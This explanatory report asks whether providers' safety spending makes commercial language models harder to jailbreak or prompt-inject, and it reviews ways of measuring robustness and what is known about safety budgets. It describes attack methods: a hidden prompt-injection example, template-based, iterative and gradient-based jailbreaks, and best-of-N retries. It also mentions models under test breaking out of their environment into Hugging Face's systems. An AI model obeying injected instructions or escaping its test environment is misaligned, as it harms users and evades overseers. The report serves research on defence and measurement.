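# Does safety investment make commercial language models more robust to adversarial attacks?

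## What are safety investment and robustness to attack?

A commercial language model is an AI model that a company runs on its own computers and sells access to through a chat site, an app or a programming interface. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon, and some people try to get around those refusals. Robustness is how well a model and its safeguards hold up when someone deliberately tries to make them fail. Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that a provider devotes to making its models safe, along with the delays it accepts for that purpose. It is harder than it looks to establish whether this investment makes models more robust, as one would expect, partly because providers spend only some of it on defending against attackers, and partly because the spending can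 fail in many ways to produce a model that is hard to break.

### The system under attack

The trained model is only one part of what a customer uses. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters, which the provider first sets by training on a large body of text and then adjusts by further training. This later training teaches the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. The provider also adds classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check the request or the answer and flag or block harmful exchanges. Some classifiers use the main model's internal signals instead of its text. Staff also review flagged conversations, close abusers' accounts, pay outsiders who report weaknesses, and fix those weaknesses.

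A "safeguard" is any technical measure of this sort, whether trained into the model or placed around it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve company policies, all of which include safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy lists safety training, monitoring, account moderation, the detection and patching of jailbreaks, user verification and bug bounties as possible measures. Anthropic's policy calls for "defense in depth", which means layers of safeguards, each meant to catch what the previous one missed. It also calls for fixing weaknesses quickly enough that a successful attack does not work for long.

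Robustness is therefore a property of the deployed system more than of the model. The same model can be hard to attack in the provider's own app and easier to attack on a partner's platform with different filters, and Anthropic's policy explicitly allows for this. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, most of the system is no longer in place. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that users can switch off the surrounding monitors, remove the trained refusals cheaply, and keep their copy regardless of what the developer later fixes.

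### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the people behind them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should have refused. For example, a school might use a maths tutor built on a commercial model and instructed to give hints but never full solutions. A pupil who finds a wording that makes the tutor give the full solution has jailbroken it. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Each study sets its own threshold for "most".

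A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads, intended to make the model act against its user's interests. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a page of soup recipes, and the page's owner has hidden a line in it telling AI readers to recommend a certain brand of stock cube. The injection has worked if the summary recommends that brand.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections put different people at risk. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and the potential victims are third parties. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have opened an account with the provider. A provider can therefore penalize a jailbreaker by closing their account, but this safeguard doesn't affect an attacker who has no account and plants instructions in a web page.

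Company policies focus most on people seeking help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. According to METR's comparison, Anthropic's policy distinguishes people with a basic technical background from state programmes with expert teams, since a model could help each in different ways. Cohere, a Canadian provider, names malware and child sexual exploitation as concerns. Prompt injection has a more obvious financial motive, because users now let AI agents handle tasks as sensitive as transferring assets, and an attacker who hijacks such an agent could steal them. Many attackers intend no harm and are either curious or part of a red team, meaning people paid, or programs used, to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses.

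By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Since none was unbreakable, it is more useful to measure robustness by the expert time, computing power or money needed to find a working attack. Finding such an attack took ten minutes for one system and over seven hours for another released six months later.

### What counts as safety investment

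The definition names four things because they do not rise and fall together. For example, a company can spend heavily on researchers who need few chips. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic said of its own accounts that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety research's share of the chips is a poor guide to total effort. A provider that delays a launch for another month of testing also gives up a month of sales, which may not be recorded as an expense.

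Safety investment also takes computing power, or "compute", that a laboratory could use for other things. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that can free up compute for extra safety research either by serving its customers less or by slowing its work on more capable models. Which option sacrifices less depends on how much customers stand to gain once the more capable models are finished. Gan studies the risk of catastrophe, but the same trade-off arises in defending against attacks, because a classifier that screens every exchange uses chips that could have served customers. Stronger safeguards also lead to over-refusal, the refusing or blocking of harmless requests, and much of that burden falls on users.

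Only part of safety investment concerns attackers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a roughly correct distinction between misuse and loss of control. Whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and how developers test them, while whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it and how well anyone can look inside it. Research on models' own goals, including whether a model would deceive its developers, concerns loss of control, and a model with faultless goals might still be tricked by an attacker.

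OpenAI provided an example in August 2026, the month after models it was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and introduced monitoring that adds about a fifth to the compute used by the work it covers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* groups the measures under securing research environments, monitoring models' written reasoning, and alignment research. These are safety investments by any reasonable definition, but none of them directly makes it harder for a paying customer to find a jailbreak. They may help indirectly, since a team that learns to monitor its own models can apply the skill to customers' conversations,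 but one cannot assume that they do.

Better accounting of compute would make investment in robustness easier to measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish compute accounts that list classifiers that check for misuse separately from research that does not advance capabilities. This is the right distinction for studying robustness, but it is incomplete. Under their rule, any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Training a model to ignore stray commands in a web page probably makes it both more useful and harder to attack, so that training could be counted as capabilities work. A headline figure for safety's share of compute also can't be read as spending on robustness. The figure in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* covers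 research and development, whereas classifiers that screen customers' traffic are a running cost.

### From budget to harm avoided

Between the money and its purpose lie several steps:

budget → work done → safeguards deployed → attacker's cost → harm avoided

The losses at each link multiply. If each of the four links passed on half of the effort that reached it, a sixteenth of the original effort would reach the end, and if any link passed on nothing, no effort would reach the end. A study showing that a new classifier stops more attacks in the laboratory, for example, is evidence about only one link, so it does not show that bigger budgets prevent harm.

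The first link, from budget to work, can fail because of how companies label their spending. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that holds up even when companies reframe their work to avoid the capabilities category, and they concede that the boundaries are fuzzy. A provider under pressure to show a large safety budget has a reason to count ordinary product work as safety spending, which would increase the budget without adding any work on attacks.

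Safety work may also never reach users. A company may decide not to deploy a defence its researchers built because it slows responses or blocks too many harmless requests, or it may deploy the defence in only one product. The UK AI Security Institute attributes some of the differences it found between systems to companies' decisions about which systems get the most advanced safeguards. An outsider who reads the research paper and then tests a product without the defence could wrongly conclude that the defence does not work.

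A safeguard makes the attacks it covers harder but may not affect others. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of the UK institute put the time to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Some of this difference is deliberate, since providers build certain monitors for one category of request, and categories with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying legitimate users. Investment in biological safeguards may be very worthwhile, but it does little to prevent fraud.

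The last link is the weakest, or at least the hardest to observe. An attacker who finds one model too hard to break can turn to another. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber capability of closed models from six to seven months earlier. On that estimate, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model keeps a given cyber capability from determined attackers for about half a year. That delay is still useful. The UK AI Security Institute calls such a gap an "adaptation buffer", time in which defenders can prepare before a capability becomes cheap and common. The institute also cautions that whether a model complies with a harmful request is an imperfect sign of risk, because the answer may be wrong or of no use to a novice. Some successful attacks would therefore lead to no harm.

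There is also no good count of harm to compare with. Polls by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had suffered a cyber incident. Safeguards might explain this, but it is equally possible that attackers had gained little from the models, or that a poll of the general public cannot detect this kind of attack. For most purposes, then, researchers can confidently measure the effects of safety investment only as far as the resources an attacker needs.

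### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether safety investment works may be asking any of three questions. C(B) is the attacker's cost when a provider spends B on resisting attacks.

- Does any investment help? This compares C(B) with C(0), the cost of attacking the same system with no such spending behind it.
- How much does the next dollar help? This is the slope of C at the present budget.
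- Do providers that spend more do better? This compares different companies, each with its own budget and its own model.

A hypothetical example shows how far the answers can diverge. An expert breaks a company's model in ten minutes without safeguards, in six hours after the company spends five million dollars on safety, and in six and a half hours after it spends another five million. The investment helped overall, but the second five million dollars added only thirty minutes. A rival spends twenty million dollars, and an expert breaks its model in two hours, perhaps because the rival has more products to cover or spent the money on a domain the expert did not test. A comparison of the two companies would suggest that spending makes models weaker.

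Comparisons between real companies can also mislead because providers do not set their safety budgets at random. METR observes that more powerful systems will attract more sophisticated attempts to get round their restrictions. A provider that expects such attempts has reason to spend more, much as a city with a lot of burglary has reason to hire more police. Safety spending can therefore look useless or even harmful in the raw figures.

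The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences between systems mostly to the effort and resources that companies put into developing, testing and deploying defences. Its testers have worked with the leading companies, so this is an informed judgement, and it supports a yes to the first question and a tentative yes to the third. It does not establish how much another million dollars would help a provider that already defends its models well, which someone drawing up a budget needs to know.

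### Why capability does not settle the matter

The UK AI Security Institute found little sign that more capable models are more robust. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. A stronger link would be plausible, because a more capable model should better understand what a user intends and what its provider's rules are, and so should be harder to fool.

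A capable model can still be vulnerable to attack, partly because capability tests measure average performance on questions that weren't chosen to make the model fail, while robustness depends on the worst input a motivated person can find. A model that handles 999 of 1,000 requests correctly has an excellent average, but an attacker with enough time will look for the one it gets wrong. Models are also useful largely because they readily follow instructions, which can make them vulnerable to prompt injections, since these consist of instructions.

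A more capable model can even make a system less secure. The institute gives the example of a provider that upgrades its main model but keeps an older, weaker monitor. The attacker and the model may then be able to communicate in ways the monitor cannot follow. Attackers also have more to gain from a successful attack on a more capable model.

Capability can still help the defence. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, one of the training techniques the institute mentions in connection with recent progress, teaches a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. A model that reasons better should benefit more from this training, but someone still has to write the rules, run the training and pay a red team to attack the result.

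## How is robustness measured?

The most common measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. A tester draws up a list of requests that the model should refuse, applies an attack to each one, and has a person or another model judge whether the answers are harmful. The rate depends on the model, but also on how many attempts the tester allows, which requests are on the list, how well the grader works and what counts as success. Changing any one of these test conditions can shift the same model's rate by tens of percentage points.

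### The number of attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work on the next try. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), an attacker who tries 392 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The number 392 comes from a real comparison of two attacks, which Microsoft researchers Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues re-examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). The people who ran that comparison gave their own attack 392 tries at each request and the rival attack one. They concluded from success rates of 89% and 31% that their attack was more effective, but the rates don't show this because the number of tries was unequal. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 requests from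 another study to a small Llama 2 model fifty times each, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was graded harmful. The best of that study's seventeen jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model, although with a different grader.

Two models with the same attack success rate on a single attempt can also have different rates after repeated attempts. For example, given 100 harmful requests, one model might have a 2% chance of answering each request on each attempt, while another always answers the same two and never the other 98. Both have a success rate of 2% on the first attempt. After 100 attempts at each request, the first model will have answered about 87 of them at least once, and the second still only two.

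In Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the measured success rate of attacks could depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 99% by the 25th attempt, so some test cases were probably much harder than others. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts.

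Requests differ so much in difficulty that extrapolating from a few attempts to many is risky. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by giving each request its own probability of success. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) suggests that the success rate follows no fixed power law as attempts increase, and that fitted curves depend heavily on the few hardest requests when the set is small.

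Attacks can also be made in a single message or spread over a conversation. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared the two and found that spreading attacks over a conversation lowered their success rate by 35 percentage points for one model and raised it by 55 for another. A ranking of models based on single-message attacks may therefore not hold for conversations.

### Requests, graders and the meaning of success

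Some lists of harmful requests include harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 160 requests they reused included questions about how adult websites charge their subscribers and how to do well on adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, all supposedly against OpenAI's rules, they judged one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two fine. A model that answers such questions may be doing what its provider intended, but every answer raises the attack success rate. If the provider then trained the model to refuse them, the model would look more robust when it was only over-refusing.

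People are usually the most trustworthy graders, but a large test can produce tens of thousands of answers or more, so most researchers use a language model instead. Its errors distort the result in a predictable way. Let a be the true success rate, h the share of harmful answers that the grader correctly flags, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average,

measured success rate = h × a + f × (1 − a)

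Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both produce harmful answers 50% of the time, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first model's answers, the grader catches 76% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second model's answers, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. The models are equally robust, so the 14-point difference comes entirely from the grader. Safety spending that changed only the style of a model's refusals could produce a similar difference.

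Automated graders can have high error rates on answers from attacked models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four such graders with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models and found that the graders did only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only answers that another automated grader had flagged as harmful. This left out the easy refusals, so the graders would score better on a full set of answers. But the successes that an attacker reports come from this flagged group.

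A poor grader inflates measured success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, an attack that makes 1,000 attempts at a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer. Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rate by the grader's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. They also found that evaluations become more reliable when testers collect several flagged answers per request.

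Even a perfect grader needs a definition of a successful attack. Schwinn and colleagues' labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if the instructions would not work. Anthropic applied a stricter standard when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, the company concluded that some of the outputs did not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, already public information. Under the looser definition, the remaining outputs might well count as successful jailbreaks. Providers have an obvious interest in the stricter definition, but it also better reflects whether the attacker gained anything, which is what matters.

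Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark uses a graded score instead of a single yes-or-no verdict. For each harmful request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains usable information. The score is the percentage of these questions that a panel of three models answers yes to. The benchmark also measures over-refusal by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. In September 2025 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 13 out of 100 but refused 21% of the harmless requests, while OpenAI's o3 scored 16 and refused only 7%. Most customers would probably prefer o3's result, although it would rank lower on attack success rate alone.

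### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A test that uses a fixed set of attacks is easy to repeat and exposes every model to the same attacks. But real attackers can change their methods in response to a defence. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes how defences with near-perfect results against fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore only a lower limit on how vulnerable a model is.

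Public tests are a particular problem for research on spending, because a provider can direct its money at the attacks they contain. Its score will then improve even if the model is no harder for anyone else to break. A fairer test would let attackers study the new defence and adjust to it, with the same time and resources before and after the investment. Such a test is harder to repeat, since two teams of attackers will not try the same things. Testers can partly make up for this by also running a fixed set of held-out attacks, which can be repeated and which the developers could not have trained against.

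### The attacker's cost

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that every model can be broken, which makes success rates less informative. Testers therefore also measure how much expert time, money or computing power an attack takes, which computer security specialists call the "work factor". The institute counts expert hours, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the cost in dollars for four leading models.

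Expert hours come closest to measuring the effort of a skilled human attacker. But they vary between experts, and a test that ends without a jailbreak gives only a minimum for the time needed, so analysts need statistical methods designed for waiting times. Dollars let testers add labour, computing and access fees together, but if computing becomes cheaper, every model looks weaker even though no safeguard has changed. Computing power is the easiest measure to reproduce, since the number of arithmetic operations in an attack doesn't depend on who runs it or on which chips. But it leaves out human ingenuity. A ready-made attack takes very little computing to run because someone else has already designed it.

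### Risk as a function of computing power

Ehghaghi and colleagues developed the computing-power approach in June 2026. In their tests, an attack receives a harmful request and has up to ten steps. At each step, the model answers and a grader decides whether the answer is unsafe. If it is, the attack stops. Otherwise, the attack changes its input and tries again.

One pass through a model takes roughly 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes. A model with eight billion parameters therefore needs about four trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs, to write an answer of 250 tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations of every model involved, including the grader and any model that writes the attacks. For each number of steps n, they then calculate two quantities:

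- R(n), the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded within n steps.
- F(n), the average number of operations per request up to that point, with nothing added after a success.

Plotting R against F gives the risk-compute curve. The curve of a robust model rises slowly, because the attacker has to spend a lot for each additional success. To compare models by a single number, they use

compute to 50% risk = the smallest F(n) for which R(n) ≥ 0.5

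If the attack never succeeds on half of the requests within ten steps, this number is infinite.

One study tested ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 harmful requests from one public benchmark and 100 from another, running every test ten times. It used three classes of attack. Template-based attacks insert the request into ready-made prompts, iterative attacks have a second model rewrite it in response to the target's answers, and gradient-based attacks use the target's parameters to search for an input that works. Gradient-based attacks require by far the most computation.

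One set of tests measured the robustness of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, at different stages of its training. The table gives the attack success rate after ten steps on the larger benchmark and, in brackets, the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in TFLOPs.

| Stage of training | Gradient-based | Iterative | Template-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any further training | 1.00 (59) | 1.00 (11) | 1.00 (9) |
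| After imitating example answers | 0.31 (never) | 0.42 (never) | 0.50 (52) |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 0.52 (521) | 0.75 (80) | 0.67 (41) |
| After practising tasks with checkable answers | 0.54 (504) | 0.79 (72) | 0.90 (26) |

The first stage of further training made the model much harder to break, but the later stages undid part of the gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that rewards for checkable answers can make appropriate refusals a lower priority. A provider that tested its model after the first stage but released it after the last would badly overestimate its robustness, especially against template-based attacks, which need the fewest resources of the three attack types.

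Model size had a less consistent effect. Among three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose from 20 TFLOPs for the smallest (half a billion parameters) to 400 for the largest (seven billion) with gradient-based attacks, but only from 8 to 23 with template-based ones. Much of the twentyfold increase arises because the largest version has about fifteen times as many parameters as the smallest, so each attack step takes about fifteen times as much compute even if the model resists no better. Success rates after ten steps are more informative. Gradient-based attacks succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 73% to the largest, while template-based attacks fell only from 99% to 94%.

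The most useful comparison for the question of investment is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training. The extra training lowered the success rate of iterative attacks after ten steps from 0.98 to 0.75 and raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk from 31 to 45 TFLOPs. It made little difference to template-based attacks, whose success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.83. However, the success rate of gradient-based attacks rose from 0.36 to 0.67, and they reached 50% risk at 189 TFLOPs, a level they never reached against the original model. The results on the second benchmark followed much the same pattern.

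The same training therefore made the model both harder and easier to break, depending on the attack. The average of the three success rates was 0.73 before the training and 0.75 after it, so someone who looked only at the average might conclude that the money was wasted. The results also depend on the attacker's computing power. With little of it, iterative attacks worked better against the safety-trained version than against the original. The training helped against them only when the attacker had more.

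Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the split to the training data, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language rather than the odd strings that gradient-based searches tend to find. Which result matters more depends on the product. Customers of a closed commercial model don't have its parameters, so they can't run a gradient-based attack on it directly. They can develop one on an open-weight model and transfer it, but when the researchers simulated this, the attack worked on only 15% of requests, and more computing power hardly helped. A provider of a closed model therefore has reason to give more weight to the improvement against iterative attacks. Attackers can run gradient-based attacks directly on an open-weight model, so the deterioration against those attacks counts in full.

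The gains also differed by kind of harm. On the safety-trained model, template-based attacks needed about five times as much computing power to reach 50% risk for harassment as for cybercrime. An overall average could therefore improve even if the category that most worries a provider does not.

These results come from small models without the classifiers that protect commercial ones. The attacks were not adaptive and ran for only ten steps, and the automated grader may have made the kind of errors that Schwinn and colleagues describe. The results are therefore a poor guide to how hard a current commercial system is to break. The method would apply better to commercial systems than the numbers do, although an attacker who uses a closed model pays the provider's prices rather than the cost of running the model.

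### The resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, compares each model with itself. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define

resilience gap = share of safe answers without attacks − share of safe answers under attack

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports a test of 39 open-weight models on 1,200 harmful requests, first as written and then in versions altered by a range of known attacks. Answers to both sets were graded in the same way. On average, the share of safe answers fell from 79.89% for the original requests to 60.07% for the altered ones. Each model also received a grade on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent", and 35 of the 39 got a lower grade under attack.

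Comparing the same model's answers with and without an attack separates ordinary refusals from resistance to attack, which a single success rate mixes together. But the gap between the two scores is misleading on its own, because a model that already gives many unsafe answers has less room to get worse. For requests for sexual content, the share of safe answers fell by only 6 points, from 59% to 53%, while for hateful content it fell by 26 points, from 89% to 63%. Sexual content had the smallest gap even though the models did worse on it in both conditions. Safety spending can also widen the gap without making a model less robust. If a provider improves ordinary refusals from 80% to 90% and the score under attack stays at 60%, the gap grows from 20 to 30 points, although the model is no easier to attack.

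Measured robustness also depends on which attacks are tested. Goel and colleagues found that a few tactics accounted for most of the successful attacks, and since the benchmark weights all tactics equally, adding weak ones makes every model look more robust. They also state that the benchmark does not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Using the same grader with and without attacks does not remove its errors. When Goel and colleagues checked the grader on attacked examples, it missed 17.1% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. If it wrongly flagged safe answers at that rate in the benchmark, a model that gave only safe answers would score about 70% under attack. Without attacks, the average model scored almost 80%, more than that error rate would allow, so the grader presumably makes this mistake less often there. Some of the 20-point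 gap may therefore come from the grader.

The benchmark is also of limited use for comparing companies so far, because its published results cover only open-weight models and don't name them. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026 but still describes the benchmark on its website as a draft release.

### Are the answers still useful?

An attacker who gets past a refusal may still get a bad answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to judge dangerous instructions. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, for example by instructing a model not to discuss mathematics, or by rewording sums so that they were about bombs. Then they jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They define

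jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

where the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model did not refuse. A model that falls from 90% to 60% has a jailbreak tax of one third. Across eight jailbreaks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and it had no clear connection with how often a jailbreak worked. Two attacks with the same success rate can therefore be very different in how much they help an attacker.

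Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones when jailbroken, but newer evidence suggests that more capable models lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering, and only 2% under the strongest attack.

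The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that require reasoning than on questions that require recall. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent on a longer task, the loss was 40%, so jailbreaks may still hamper complicated projects. The study covers one company's models and uses harmless multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for harmful work. Anthropic's current classifiers also block most of the 28 jailbreaks, so an attacker using those would not receive the answers, however good they were.

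The tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, makes the benefit of safeguards harder to measure. Better safeguards push attackers towards more elaborate jailbreaks, and Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that add more text to a request tend to reduce accuracy more. Some of the benefit of a safeguard may therefore be that attackers get worse answers, which a success rate does not measure. This benefit shrinks as models improve, even if the safeguards stay the same, so Zhu and colleagues advise providers not to rely on it when they argue that a model is safe to release.

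### Which measures suit a study of spending?

To test whether safety spending improves robustness, researchers need a measure that still shows changes in robustness when every model can be broken, and that a provider can't improve just by making its model refuse more. The expert hours and dollars needed to break a model meet the first requirement best. Neither meets the second, so researchers should also report how often the model refuses harmless requests. They should give attackers the same resources before and after the investment, and have people check a sample of the grader's decisions for each model and each class of attack.

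| Measure | What it misses | Use in a study of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one attempt | What a persistent attacker achieves | Cheap first check |
| Success rate after many attempts | The cost of each attempt; it also accumulates grader errors | Good if the number of attempts is fixed and people confirm the successes |
| Graded harm score with over-refusal (Scale AI) | Attacks outside a fixed list | Good companion to a cost measure, since it shows what users lose |
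| Resilience gap (Goel and colleagues) | How safe the model was to begin with | Only together with the two scores behind it |
| Expert hours | Differences between experts; attackers with other skills | One of the best, but expensive and based on few experts |
| Dollars | Whether safeguards or prices have changed | One of the best if the study holds prices constant |
| Compute to 50% risk (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | Human ingenuity; how useful the answers are | Good for two versions of one model, with each class of attack kept separate |
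| Jailbreak tax (Nikolić and colleagues) | Whether the jailbreak works in the first place | As a correction to a success rate, measured anew for each model |

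## How much do providers spend on safety, and what can be seen from outside?

Expert hours and dollars measure what an attacker has to spend. To relate either to safety investment, a researcher also needs to know what the provider spent, but outsiders have very little information about that. They have one company's estimate of how it used its chips in one week, some company accounts that do not break down costs by purpose, and indirect indicators such as publications and staff numbers.

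### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a laboratory divides its compute. Anthropic chose compute partly because outsiders could check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips take up space and draw electricity, so their use is easier to audit than how employees divide their working day.

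For the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, Anthropic calculated

safety share = compute for safety research / all compute for AI research and development

and got about 6%, as IT之家 reported. Counting only the research and development that AI carries out, the share was about 12%. Large training runs probably explain much of the difference, since they add a great deal to the total. Because safety research rarely needs runs of that size, a 6% share of compute could go with a much larger share of the staff.

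Anthropic calls the 6% estimate conservative because it excludes the compute that runs safety classifiers and work that improves both capabilities and safety. If that work took another 10% of research compute, for example, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 16%, depending on how much of it counted as safety. Training against attacks can be work of this kind, so the estimate may exclude most of the compute that Anthropic uses for robustness, while including research unrelated to attackers.

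One week is also a short sample. Suppose a laboratory uses 6 units of compute for safety research and 94 for everything else. If a training run ends and the other use falls to 54 units, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% even though nobody has done any more safety work.

The percentage also depends on which total is used. Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposal for compute accounts with a made-up company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for safeguard classifiers, with most of the rest serving customers or idle. The other research is about 6% of research compute, similar to Anthropic's figure. If the classifiers are included, the same company could truthfully report that 8% of its total compute goes to work other than capabilities research and serving customers.

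This makes it hard to compare providers. OpenAI's figure for its new monitoring, about a fifth, is a share of the compute used by the work being monitored, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 6%. Figures from Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX's AI division would be comparable only if they were shares of the same total and followed the same rule for counting work with two purposes. Anthropic describes its measurements as a prototype and says that comparisons between laboratories still need a common method and independent checks.

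Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They could check the compute figures, but the public might not learn much more. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A detailed breakdown of research spending could also help competitors, so evaluators might be able to confirm a safety budget but not publish it.

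### What company accounts contain

Financial accounts are more thorough than a one-week estimate, but they sort costs mainly by what the money buys. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for compute to develop models, $2.7 billion for compute to serve customers, and about $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. It used similar categories for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published detailed accounts when they listed their shares, and none of the three breakdowns has a category for safety.

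Based on these numbers, safety research would have cost very roughly $250 million in 2025 if it had taken the same 6% share of development compute. This estimate applies a share from July 2026 to the previous year's costs, and it leaves out salaries and classifiers. How much of the $250 million would have gone to resisting attacks is unknown.

Anthropic has since grown so much that even the total is out of date. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $4.5 billion in all of 2025, according to the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The post is a close reading of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus filed in October for its planned sale of shares. US accounting rules require companies to report broad categories of cost, such as research and development, but not to list safety separately. Safety research would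 ordinarily count as research and development, and running classifiers as part of the cost of serving customers.

A prospectus is also unlikely to give a generous estimate of safety spending, because prospective shareholders may see such spending as lost profit. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the document. A company writing for the general public has the opposite incentive. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them. This is compatible with the 6%, because effort includes staff and policy work, but it is too vague to test.

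Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. This allows them to spend on safety at shareholders' expense but does not require them to spend a minimum amount.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI did give a figure in July 2023, when it pledged that over four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to working out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to do this work.

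Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. The same month, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%, citing people familiar with the team's work.

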